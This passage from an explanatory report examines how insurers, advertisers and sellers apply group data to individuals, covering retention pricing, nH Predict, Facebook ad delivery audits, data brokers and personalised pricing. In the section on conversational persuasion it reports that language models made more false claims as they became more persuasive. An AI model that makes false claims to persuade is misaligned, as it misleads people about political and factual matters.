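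The resulting price changes were much simpler than the method used to calculate them. Hardly anyone would have received a substantial reduction, however much they were overpaying according to the new model. Increases would have been capped at about 5%, or at 20% for customers already paying more than about $1,884 every six months. The Markup built a small decision tree from customers' current premiums, the changes they were due and a few other facts, and the tree put 99.7% of a test sample in the right category. The table shows three customers' six-month premiums.

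| Customer | Current premium | Change due under the new risk model | Change Allstate proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 32 | $814 | +$178 | +$39 |
| Man, 32 | $2,617 | +$568 | +$522 |
| Woman, 45 | $1,500 | −$807 | −$3 |

The Markup called the result a "suckers list" of big spenders. Yet the second man would have paid slightly less than his estimated risk justified. He could complain that the first man, who was due the same percentage increase, got a much better deal. Only the 53% of customers due a reduction would have overpaid for their risk. They were due a median reduction of $150, but Allstate proposed $1.92. Customers aged 63 or over were the most likely to be in this group.

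Allstate said it wanted to limit disruption to customers, and that a uniform mathematical method was less arbitrary than the judgement it replaced. It called the reporting misleading because the plan never took effect. Maryland's regulator had rejected the plan in May 2014 for treating customers with the same risk differently, though Allstate maintains that it withdrew the filing. In 2020, Allstate's plans in at least ten other states mentioned retention models, but the company would not say whether those models worked the same way.

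California customers sued Allstate over the same practice in 2015. The Markup (2022) reported on documents alleging that Allstate had overcharged loyal customers in the state by $1 billion. Allstate settled for $25 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the deal. It covers more than 1.2 million policyholders, according to TZ Legal's *$25 Million Class Action Settlement Regarding Allstate Auto Insurance Pricing*. Top Class Actions reported an expected payment of $12.40 per policyholder.

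Regulators were still warning insurers about price optimization in late 2026. Insurance Journal's *Price Optimization and Insurance* (2026) counts at least 18 states, plus the District of Columbia, that expressly ban it. In September, Texas reminded insurers that it is illegal there. In the Texas Department of Insurance's *TDI issues guidance to safeguard consumers from discriminatory pricing* (2026), commissioner Amanda Crawford described the rule as "pricing risk, not pricing the customer." The same release lists gender among the ordinary factors in car insurance, so Texas permits a factor that the EU bars. Rabb's *Is Price Optimization Raising its Head Again?* (2026) reports that West Virginia's commissioner gave a similar warning without explaining what prompted it.

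No privacy rule would have stopped Allstate's plan, because an insurer already knows its customers' ages, cars and premiums. Any prediction that someone will tolerate a price rise has to come from how other customers behaved. A ban on using such predictions, like the one in Texas, addresses the harm directly, but regulators have to detect the practice to enforce it. Louisiana's chief insurance actuary told The Markup that regulators did not know the names of half the models that insurers use.

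### Paying for the average patient

Insurers can also use predictions to decide what they pay out. The program nH Predict estimates how long a patient recovering from a serious illness or injury will need care, for example in a nursing home, by comparing them with earlier patients. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, used it through its subsidiary naviHealth for members of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance for older people.

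Patients and their families sued in November 2023. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota summarises their claim that the companies used nH Predict to deny care in breach of members' insurance agreements. UnitedHealth has said that the program only guides care and does not make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs also alleged that patients who appealed against denials won more than 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% of members appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the success rate does not show that 90% of the estimates were wrong. The low appeal rate suggests that few of the wrong estimates would be discovered.

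An estimate of this kind can be correct on average for a group but wrong for every patient in it. Suppose that of 100 similar patients, 80 are ready to go home after 14 days and 20 need 30 days. The average is 17.2 days. If the insurer stops paying after 17, it covers more days than the first 80 need and cuts off the other 20 almost two weeks early. Helping those 20 requires someone to examine the patient on day 17, not better data on past patients.

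According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, the remaining claims in the case concern whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its own documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The case therefore does not directly test that objection. An insurer that had made no such promise would be harder to sue on this ground.

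The dispute was still at the evidence stage in the second half of 2026. On 9 March a magistrate judge had ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents about its automated claims processes. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) attributes the breadth of the order to the claims' focus on what the plan promised. In August the parties were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a "filed-rate" defence, based on the rule that courts do not second-guess premiums that regulators have approved. The plaintiffs want to recover the extra amount that members paid for a plan whose promises UnitedHealth allegedly broke, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). On that theory, a member could have lost money even if UnitedHealth never refused them a claim.

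### Colorado's test for unfair discrimination

Colorado has tried to make insurers look for group harms themselves. A 2021 law, described in the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), prohibits insurers from using outside data or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability or gender identity. The state's insurance regulator started with life insurers and extended its rules to car and health insurers in 2025. The Casualty Actuarial Society lists credit scores and shopping patterns as examples of outside data, and notes that the amended rules also name data from monitored driving. Insurers must set up board-level oversight. They must also correct any unfair discrimination that the required testing detects, according to Debevoise's *Colorado Approves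 Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025).

The regulator published a draft of the test for life insurers in September 2023, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*. It has four steps:

1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race or ethnicity, using a version of BISG that adds first names.
2. It compares approval rates for Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with the rate for white applicants.
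3. It compares the premiums that each group pays for the same amount of cover.
4. If a gap is statistically significant and reaches five percentage points for approvals, or 5% for premiums, the insurer tests its outside data variable by variable to find the cause.

Errors in the first step can make a gap in approval rates look smaller than it is. Suppose an insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 83% of Black applicants, and a fifth of the people in each estimated group belong to the other. If those people have the approval rates of their true group, the measured rates are 88.6% and 84.4%. The measured gap is 4.2 points instead of the real seven, so the insurer never reaches the fourth step. Prince and Schwarcz would allow or even require companies to collect protected traits directly. This would avoid the problem, but applicants would have to disclose those traits.

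The draft also covers less than the law does, because it tests only for race and ethnicity. Neither the draft nor the law would help the nurse who drives home late, since people who work nights are not a protected group. Prince and Schwarcz suggest a broader rule that would prohibit any rating factor the state has not approved. A regulator could then consider whether late-night driving should count before any insurer charged for it. The drawback is that insurers would be slower to adopt factors that lower prices for careful drivers.

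Colorado has not adopted the test. Until it does, life, car and health insurers need not describe any such testing in their annual reports, according to a bulletin that the regulator reissued on 10 June 2026 (ResourcePro, *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*). The other requirements still apply, and car and health insurers had to comply with them in full by 1 July 2026.

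## How do advertisers turn group data into decisions about individuals?

Advertisers decide whether to show an offer to people who haven't asked for one, whereas insurers can only price people who ask for cover. An American lender that refuses an applicant has to give reasons, but someone who never sees an advertisement for a flat or a job usually doesn't find out that it existed.

### From a customer list to an audience

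Suppose a furniture company has 10,000 customers and wants to reach more people like them. It uploads their names, email addresses and phone numbers to Facebook, which matches them to accounts to form a seed list. The company then picks a country and a share of that country's population, from 1% to 10%. Facebook selects that many people whom a model rates as similar to the seed customers, and this group is called the look-alike audience.

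Facebook doesn't publish the model, but an ordinary way to build one is to train it to distinguish the seed customers from a random sample of other users, then run it on every user in the country and keep the highest scorers. In a country of 100 million people, a 1% audience contains a million, and almost all of them may never have dealt with the advertiser. The advertiser doesn't learn who they are, because it only pays Facebook to reach them.

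The model picks up whatever the seed customers have in common, including traits the company never considered. In March 2019 Facebook settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and others over discriminatory housing advertisements. It agreed not to use age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, ZIP code or stated romantic interest to build look-alike audiences for housing, credit and job advertisements. Facebook called the new version Special Ad Audiences.

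In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues tested the change. They made seed lists of 10,000 New York voters with a known share of men and women, built both kinds of audience from each list, and ran the same bland ad for Google's search engine to every audience.

| Seed list | People who saw the ad, look-alike audience | People who saw the ad, Special Ad Audience |
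|---|---|---|
| All women | 96.1% women | 91.2% women |
| All men | Over 99% men | Over 95% men |

Removing gender or age barely changed the result, because other facts about users carry the same information, as they do in insurance pricing. The researchers also used Facebook's employees as a seed list, as an employer might when looking for recruits similar to its staff, and the audience leaned heavily towards men aged 25 to 34. They did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement, because it had removed the fields it promised to remove.

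### The predictions that brokers sell

A company can also buy predictions from data brokers, which collect and sell information about people. In The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026), an investigation with CalMatters and Consumer Reports, volunteers used new state privacy laws to request their files. More than 100 files had come back by September 2026, and those from Acxiom, a large broker, were the most detailed.

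Acxiom's predictions in these files covered more than 3,000 categories. Many were scores out of 100, such as a person's chance of buying a Tesla Cybertruck or spending money at Nike. Others estimated how much someone drank, their body mass index, whether they could pay medical bills or were short of food, and how likely they were to get a mammogram. Such estimates, like Target's pregnancy score, don't require anyone's medical records.

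Tracey Reed, who works for a nonprofit in Oregon, received 58 pages on her income, jobs, education and spending, with the coordinates of where she supposedly lived. She said much of it was wrong. *Data brokers have detailed files on you* (Lecher, 2026) describes another file that contained six different guesses at one person's age. Nobody has measured the error rate across Acxiom's files, and people who request their data may not be typical. But a broker can sell a prediction that is wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 10% of all households are short of food, compared with 25% of the households on a broker's list. Three-quarters of the list would be wrongly flagged, yet a lender selling expensive short-term loans would reach two and a half times as many households short of food per advertisement as by choosing at random.

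The files also named more than 100 buyers, a disclosure that Minnesota and Oregon now require. They included the insurers GEICO and State Farm, the banks Citi, JPMorgan Chase and US Bank, and the drug maker Janssen. We can't tell from the names how the buyers used the data. An insurer may have used it only to decide who got leaflets, and Consumer Reports itself uses broker data to estimate who might become a member. General Motors, which sold its drivers' data, was also a buyer. It appears in California's register of more than 500 data brokers, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026).

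### The auction

Choosing an audience only makes people eligible to see an advertisement. Each time a user scrolls to an advertising slot, Facebook holds an automatic auction among all the advertisements for which that user is eligible. The one with the highest total value wins:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking the ad. This prediction about one person is based largely on how other people have behaved. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Facebook bids for them.

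Suppose a timber company offers $2 for each click on a job advertisement and wants to reach both Victor and Nadia. Facebook estimates that Victor has a 3% chance of clicking and Nadia a 1% chance. Leaving quality scores aside, the advertisement is worth 6 cents for Victor and 2 cents for Nadia. If the best rival advertisement is worth 4 cents for both, Victor sees the job and Nadia sees the rival. Nadia can't click on an advertisement she never sees, so Facebook gets no evidence that its estimate for her was too low.

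### Ali and colleagues' delivery experiments

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) set out to measure this effect in *Discrimination through optimization*. They spent over $8,500 on Facebook advertisements that ran at the same time and targeted the same audience but differed in one respect, such as the image or the budget. Any difference in who saw the advertisements therefore had to come from the platform and the market.

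Facebook reports the gender of an advertisement's viewers but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from location. They used North Carolina's public voter records to build an audience of white voters from one set of cities, including Raleigh, and an equal number of Black voters from another set, including Charlotte. Someone who saw the advertisement in Charlotte was then counted as Black. To check that they were not just measuring differences between places, the researchers built a second audience with the cities reversed. They could not classify the views from outside both areas, which were about 10% of the total.

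| Advertisement | Who saw it, in the most skewed cases |
|---|---|
| Bodybuilding | Over 80% men |
| Cosmetics | Over 90% women |
| Hip-hop | Over 85% Black |
| Country music | Over 80% white |
| Jobs in the timber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier jobs | 85% women |
| Taxi company jobs | 75% Black |

Price was one of two mechanisms that produced skews like these. With the same advertisement and target audience, a campaign with a very small daily budget reached an audience that was over 55% men, while one with a large budget reached an audience that was under 45% men. This fits the idea that advertisers compete harder for women, so a low-budget campaign loses more of the auctions to show them ads.

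The other was Facebook's prediction of who would be interested. To isolate it, the researchers made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square while software could still read the picture. Delivery still differed between the two. Viewers could not have caused the difference by reacting to images they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and steered the advertisements based on the result.

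Facebook may have estimated correctly that fewer women click on ads for timber jobs. But that accuracy would not help Nadia, who is like a safe borrower refused a loan because similar people did not repay. The study covers only the researchers' own advertisements, so it doesn't show how skewed job advertisements are in general.

### Correcting delivery in housing advertisements

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, and settled the case, its first over algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing advertisements and paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. It also promised a new system to even out ad delivery, and by January 2023 it had built the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Court oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026.

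VRS compares two shares for each group. The eligible share is the group's share of all advertisement views over the past 30 days among people who fit the advertiser's criteria. The delivered share is its share of the views of this advertisement. The variance is half the sum of the gaps:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each make up half of the eligible views but men get 40% of the actual ones, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so 10% of the views would have to move from women to men. VRS reduces the variance by raising or lowering the advertiser's bids while the campaign runs. For housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views, the settlement required Meta to keep the variance at or below 10% by race for 81% of them and by gender for 91.7%. Meta doesn't ask users their race, so it has to infer it with BISG to correct the variance by race.

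Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) audited the system from outside in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran each advertisement twice, once labelled as housing, which switches VRS on, and once without the label. They avoided real housing advertisements, which advertisers must label, and used ones for hair products, golf, universities, insurance and financial services. Across 36 such pairs, half of them testing race and half gender, they found:

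- Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it.
- Variance by gender was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without VRS.
- Advertisements with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more.

The figures for race probably make VRS look more effective than it is. The researchers could not see the eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements with VRS switched on, which were bound to look close to their own average. The large difference between these advertisements and the unlabelled copies still shows that VRS changes who sees an advertisement.

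The loss of reach is a more serious problem. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the advertisement less with VRS than without it. Meta had reduced the gap partly by showing the advertisement to fewer people. When Imana and colleagues split the budget between groups themselves, they reached more people in every group than VRS did, at lower cost, so fairer delivery doesn't have to shrink the audience.

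The settlement's measure also counts views, not people. If 100 men see an advertisement once each and one woman sees it 100 times, it has zero variance by gender. Every advertisement counts equally towards the targets, whatever its size. Using a sample of political advertisements, Imana and colleagues calculated that Meta could exempt 79% of all views by leaving out the largest 19% of campaigns, which the race target would allow. They did not find that Meta had done this.

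Meta voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit advertisements, but without the settlement's targets, and the audit found little effect there. Black users made up 60% to 65% of the audience for the unlabelled hair advertisement, 55% to 60% when the researchers labelled it as credit or employment, and about 43% when they labelled it as housing. The settlement does not cover education advertisements, but *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) extended the same kind of audit to them.

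### How one campaign shapes the next

After a campaign, the advertiser wants to know which advertisements worked. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (Hogan, Chator and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the process with an invented meal-kit company. The company aims two advertisements at "busy people looking for a convenient meal", one showing a family with children and one without. When somebody later buys a meal kit, the advertising network credits one of the advertisements, often the last one the buyer saw. It adds up the credits and reports the totals. If the family version receives more credit, the company learns that its audience contains many parents. It can then aim the next campaign at busy parents and test whether they prefer healthy food.

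The company can therefore learn another trait of its audience from each round, even though it receives only totals. Each round can also repeat the skews of earlier ones. In tests by Sapiezynski and colleagues, a seed list that was half men produced a look-alike audience that was about 70% men. If the buyers resembled that audience and the company used them as its next seed list, the second campaign would start from a mostly male list.

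### Can advertising be private and still useful?

Browser makers and advertising companies have designed systems that keep more data on users' own devices and add noise to the totals that advertisers receive, usually with differential privacy. Hogan and colleagues asked whether such a system could avoid revealing anything about an audience. They modelled the whole process and set a low bar for calling it useful:

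1. The system is more likely to show people advertisements that match their traits.
2. People are more likely to respond to advertisements that match their traits.
3. The system is more likely to credit the advertisement that led to a purchase than an unrelated one.
4. The noisy totals are still good enough for a statistical test, such as a comparison of two advertisements.

Any system meeting these conditions provably reveals something about some trait of its audience, even with differential privacy at an ε below 1. It therefore fails attribute privacy, which protects facts about a whole data set.

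The proof turns on a guessing game. An advertiser has to tell from the campaign's results which of two populations its audience came from, such as one with few parents and one with many. Suppose that with no privacy protection and a campaign of n people, it guesses correctly 83% of the time. Hogan and colleagues show that in a private system it can still be right about 77% of the time if the campaign is large enough, and that "large enough" is always less than

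(100 × n / ε) × (targeting accuracy without protection / targeting accuracy with it)

If 1,000 people were enough before privacy protection, ε is 0.5, and protection halves the accuracy of targeting, the advertiser needs fewer than 400,000 people. Attribute privacy would require the results to look almost the same whichever population the audience came from, so it does not hold if the advertiser can tell the populations apart.

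The bound is an upper limit, and in the researchers' simulations the extra cost of privacy shrank as campaigns grew. A large advertiser can therefore get around the noise more easily than a small one. Dwork and Naor's similar proof needed an observer with a specially constructed clue, whereas this one needs only a routine test built into advertising platforms.

The theorem guarantees that an advertiser can learn something, such as whether busy people tend to have children, but not that it can learn anything people would mind it knowing.

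### Smoking and the book club

The link between smoking and cancer in Bun and colleagues' example of Mr S holds for smokers everywhere. Hogan and colleagues argue that advertising can produce a different kind of finding. Advertisers can upload a list of named people, such as their own mailing list, and target exactly those people. They might then find that members of one science-fiction book club have an unusually high rate of cancer. Science fiction does not cause cancer, so the finding describes only the health of these members, not of science-fiction readers in general.

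Suppose a company has a club's list of 1,000 members and shows each of them one advertisement for a cancer support service. It knows from earlier campaigns that 10% of people with cancer click on it and 1% of other people do. If 2% of the members had cancer, the company would expect about 12 clicks, but it gets 28, which suggests a rate of about 20%. Differential privacy with ε = 0.5 adds noise averaging two clicks, which changes that estimate by about two percentage points. The company therefore has good reason to think that each named member has roughly a one-in-five chance of having cancer.

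Bun and colleagues' defence of statistical inference applies to any one member of the club, since the estimate would be nearly the same without her click, but not to the club as a whole. Researchers would still have found the link between smoking and cancer if all 1,000 members had stayed out of the research, but they could not have made the finding about the club without its members. Differential privacy permits both findings because neither depends on any one person's record.

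Hogan and colleagues would like the systems that report advertising results to take account of what an advertisement is about and whom it targeted. Those systems now handle a campaign for therapy in the same way as one for clothes, but people's objections depend on such details. For example, people are more comfortable with advertisers using their relationship status to offer them a dating service than a divorce lawyer. A system with information about the subject could add enough noise to hide the share of an audience with a sensitive trait, and report the rest freely. The drawback is that designers have kept information about audiences out of the reporting systems to limit how much data any one system holds.

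### Browser proposals

Companies have made progress on the narrower goal of protecting individuals' privacy. By early 2025, Apple, Google, Meta and Mozilla had each proposed or backed a way to count sales from advertisements without revealing who bought what. A group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, was drafting a shared proposal, Privacy-Preserving Attribution, that had replaced Apple's.

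In October 2025 Google announced that it would retire most of the advertising tools in its Privacy Sandbox, citing low adoption. These included Topics, which let Chrome tell advertisers a user's broad interests; Protected Audience, which ran ad auctions on the user's device; and a tool for reporting sales. Google had already decided to keep third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people between websites. It said it would support work on a common standard at the W3C, which was left as the main route to private measurement across browsers.

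The W3C's proposal would give people real protection against an advertiser or network tracing a purchase back to them. It concerns measurement, so it would not change how a platform builds a look-alike audience or estimates who will click. Its reports would give totals for each campaign with differential privacy, like the report in the book-club example.

### Advertising in chatbots

Chatbots give advertisers a new source of inferences because people describe their plans and problems to them in full sentences. A model can also infer a good deal about users from messages that aren't about themselves. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram, except in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Meta said it would not choose advertisements based on conversations about subjects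 such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation.

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. It chose advertisements based on the topic of the conversation and, unless users turned personalisation off, their past chats and responses to earlier advertisements. OpenAI said that advertisers would not see conversations and would receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. It also said it would not place advertisements near sensitive subjects such as health or politics.

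These rules would prevent the most obvious intrusions, such as an advertisement for a clinic beneath a question about a diagnosis, but they only work when the subject is recognisably sensitive. Someone who asks a chatbot about cheap recipes, second-hand cars and a letter to their landlord has not raised a sensitive subject, but a model trained on other people's chats might still associate that combination with financial distress.

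Showing advertisers only totals protects users' words and identities, as similar limits on other platforms do. But an advertiser can still show people who ask for cheap recipes one ad for a savings account and another for a short-term loan, then use the clicks to estimate how many of them need money urgently. How it could use that estimate depends on how it chose its audience. Targeting only by topic would tell it about strangers, but if the platform let it upload a customer list, it would learn about people whose names it already had.

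## Do targeted messages and personalised prices change what people do and pay?

Choosing who sees an advertisement gives an advertiser little power unless the advertisement changes what people think, buy or pay. Researchers have tested using profiles to fit messages to people's traits and to fit prices to what a model predicts they will pay. Tailored messages have mostly brought small gains, while tailored prices raised profits by about a fifth in the best-known field test.

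### Advertisements matched to personality

*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes three sets of Facebook advertisements that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers used likes as proxies. They knew from volunteers who had taken a personality test which likes were common among, for example, extraverts, and aimed the campaigns at users with those likes. For a British beauty retailer, they showed extraverts and introverts both a lively advertisement and a quieter one.

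| Product | Trait | People reached | Effect of matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | Extraversion | 3.1 million | About 50% more purchases than mismatched advertisements |
| Crossword app | Openness | 84,000 | 38% more clicks and 31% more installations than mismatched advertisements |
| Puzzle game | Introversion | 534,000 | 30% more clicks and 20% more installations than the standard advertisement |

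The percentages are large because the baseline rates were very low. Only 390 of the 3.1 million people in the first campaign bought anything, or about one in 8,000. If the matched and mismatched advertisements reached equal numbers of people, matching produced one extra sale for roughly every 20,000 people who saw the matched version.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) raised a more basic objection in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*. The researchers who ran the advertisements chose the audiences, but Facebook's auction, which favours people likely to respond, determined which members saw each advertisement. Among the extraverts, the lively advertisement may therefore have reached keener shoppers than the quiet one. If so, some of the gap in sales came from who saw each version rather than from the match between message and personality. Ali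 and colleagues later showed that an advertisement's images affect whom Facebook shows it to.

Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. The beauty campaign gives them some support, since the software would have had to find keener buyers for the lively advertisement among extraverts and for the quiet one among introverts. But software that learns who responds to each advertisement could do that. The retailer gets its extra sales whether the advertisements made people want the product or the software found people who already did, but the difference matters more to anyone worried about manipulation.

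### Messages that a language model writes for one reader

Survey experiments avoid the delivery problem because researchers randomly assign the message each person sees. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) asked 8,587 people about their demographic traits and politics. They passed the answers to GPT-4, which wrote messages on the spot to persuade each person on a political issue. Other participants read messages GPT-4 had written without personal information.

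The messages changed people's support, but tailoring did not make them more persuasive. Tailored messages moved support by 4.83 percentage points and untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.226). Changing the number or type of traits that GPT-4 received also made no difference.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) reached a different result in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive, which equals 81% higher odds that participants would move towards their opponent's view. Without the information, GPT-4 had no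 statistically significant advantage over people.

In the largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Personalising the conversations increased persuasion by only about 0.4 percentage points on average. Further training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to use a particular strategy made it up to 27% more persuasive. The most effective approach was to fill conversations with facts and evidence, but the models also made more false claims when they became more persuasive.

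| Study | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | GPT-4 with and without personal information, one message | No detectable gain from tailoring |
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | GPT-4 with personal information and a human opponent, debate | 81% higher odds of moving towards the opponent |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | 76,977 | Models with and without personalisation, conversation | Gain of about 0.4 percentage points |

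### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. The 81% figure comes from comparing personalised GPT-4 with a human, so it combines the effect of the profile with any advantage GPT-4 already had. The other two studies compare the same model with and without a profile, which isolates the profile's effect.

The debate study was also small for its design, with 900 people spread over 12 conditions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 26% to a 161% increase in the odds, and a true effect near 26% would be much less striking. By comparison, a study of 77,000 people can precisely estimate a gain of less than half a point.

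In the debates, the model could respond to what the person said, which isn't possible with a single message. But the 2025 study also used conversations, and its gain was still small, probably because people who argue back reveal their objections, so knowing their age and party adds little. Age and party also poorly predict which argument will work on one person, just as likes poorly predicted one person's income.

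Targeting works better when the model learns from how other people reacted. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested a set of political advertisements on one sample, then trained a model to predict which advertisement would most influence which kind of person. On new people, choosing advertisements this way was at least 70% more persuasive on average than the alternatives, which included showing everyone the single best advertisement. Using more than one trait to choose the advertisement did not help further, and the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues tested.

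These experiments measure stated opinions soon after people read a message, so they are weak evidence about votes. They also fix the audience in advance and test whether a profile improves the wording. A company can instead use a profile to choose whom to target and when. For example, FTC staff working on pricing describe how a betting site might show a pop-up offer to visitors whose cursor drifts towards the button that closes the page. The wording could be the same for everyone, while the decision to show the pop-up depends on a prediction about each visitor.

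### From other people's purchases to one buyer's price

A person's willingness to pay is the most they would pay for something. A seller cannot observe it directly and sees only whether the person bought at the price offered. One customer's decision reveals little, but a seller that shows different prices to many similar customers can estimate how many would buy at each price.

The seller then applies the estimate to a new customer. If x stands for the facts it has about that customer and c for what the product costs to supply, its expected profit at price p is

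(p − c) × Pr(buy | p, x)

and it picks the price with the highest result.

Suppose an online shop sells a baby thermometer that costs the shop $10. It showed each past visitor one of three prices at random and found that those who chose fast delivery cared less about price. The table shows the results.

| Price | Fast-delivery visitors who buy | Profit per 100 | Other visitors who buy | Profit per 100 |
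|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 60% | $600 | 40% | $400 |
| $30 | 54% | $1,080 | 18% | $360 |
| $40 | 42% | $1,260 | 6% | $180 |

Ruth, a new customer, chooses fast delivery and sees a price of $40. The next visitor chooses standard delivery and sees $20. The shop doesn't know what Ruth herself would pay. Of every 100 visitors like her, 12 would have bought at $30 but not at $40, and she may be one of them.

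If 300 of the next 1,000 visitors choose fast delivery, the best single price is $30, which earns the shop $5,760 from 288 sales. Charging two prices earns 14% more, $6,580 from 406 sales. Compared with the single price, 70% of visitors see a lower price, and some who could not have afforded $30 now buy a thermometer. The other 30%, the parents in a hurry, see a higher price.

The comparison changes if the shop used to charge everyone $20. Then nobody pays less under personalised pricing, and Ruth pays twice as much.

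### The ZipRecruiter experiment

Dubé and Misra (2023), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, carried out this procedure with ZipRecruiter, a website where businesses pay a monthly fee to advertise jobs. The company was charging new small customers $99. It randomly offered 7,867 of them one of ten prices between $19 and $399. Dubé and Misra used the results to model how customers' responses to price varied with their answers on the registration form. They then tested the model's prices on new customers.

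They estimated that the best single price was about $327, which would raise expected profit by 55% over the $99 fee. Personalised prices raised it by a further 19%, for a total gain of 86%. More than 60% of customers were better off with personalised prices than with the best single price. Total consumer surplus, the gap between the most buyers would have paid and what they did pay, still fell, because customers who paid more lost more than the others gained.

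Most of the profit came from discovering that $99 was too low, which did not require any personal data. The 60% of customers who benefited did so compared with a price of about $327 that ZipRecruiter had not been charging, so the figure doesn't mean that 60% paid less than before. The buyers were also businesses, which may react differently from a parent buying a thermometer.

In Dubé and Misra's simulations, there was no simple relationship between how much data a seller has and how customers fare. With more data, a seller can offer discounts to people who wouldn't buy at a single price, or charge more to those who would have bought anyway. In the extreme case, a monopolist that knew the most each customer was willing to pay would charge exactly that, leaving buyers no surplus.

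Real sellers have imperfect predictions and face competitors, but competition helps customers less if only some firms have the data. The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) cites research by Rhodes and Zhou, who found that customers can be worse off when some firms personalise prices than when all or none do. From the limited evidence, the commission concludes that personalised pricing probably raises profits, helps some customers at others' expense, and becomes less likely to benefit customers as it gets more sophisticated.

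### What sellers use

The FTC began asking suppliers of pricing tools about their products in July 2024. Early staff findings (FTC, 2025) draw on documents from Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey, PROS, Bloomreach and Revionics, which act as intermediaries between retailers and their customers. The tools recommend prices, sort customers into segments, or rank products in search results.

The Record reported that the inputs included location, demographics, shopping habits and mouse movements. Some of the data came directly from the customer, some came from outside companies, and some was inferred.

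Several of the staff's examples don't involve changing the listed price. A pharmacy could leave regular customers out of a promotion because a model predicts that they will buy anyway, and send discount codes to people who seem to be shopping there less. A shop could put expensive thermometers at the top of the results for someone it has profiled as a new parent. Every customer would see the same price for the same product, but some would find it harder to get a discount or find a cheaper product.

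The staff also describe a more general use, in which a tool sets prices for a group of stores from aggregate transaction data on goods such as eggs or halal meat. This needs no data about individual customers. If the stores that sell the most halal meat charged more for it, Muslim customers would pay most of the increase, even though nobody had predicted any customer's religion.

All of these examples are hypothetical, and the staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Some of the six firms objected to the suggestion that their tools set individual prices. The commissioners voted 3-2 to release the findings. Ferguson, one of the two dissenters, called the timing political and wanted a finished, fact-based report.

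There is still little public evidence about particular sellers. In 2022 Target paid $5 million to settle a Californian case over an app that showed lower prices to people in the car park than to people in the store, according to Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. The app needed only a customer's location and the assumption that someone already in the store is likely to buy. New York's City Council cited a whistleblower who said that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low.

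*Council bans companies from pricing based on personal data* (The Chief, 2026) reports that an investigation by the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative found price differences of up to 23% in a grocery delivery platform's pricing experiments. Assigning prices at random is not personalised pricing, but it produces the data a seller would need to start personalising them.

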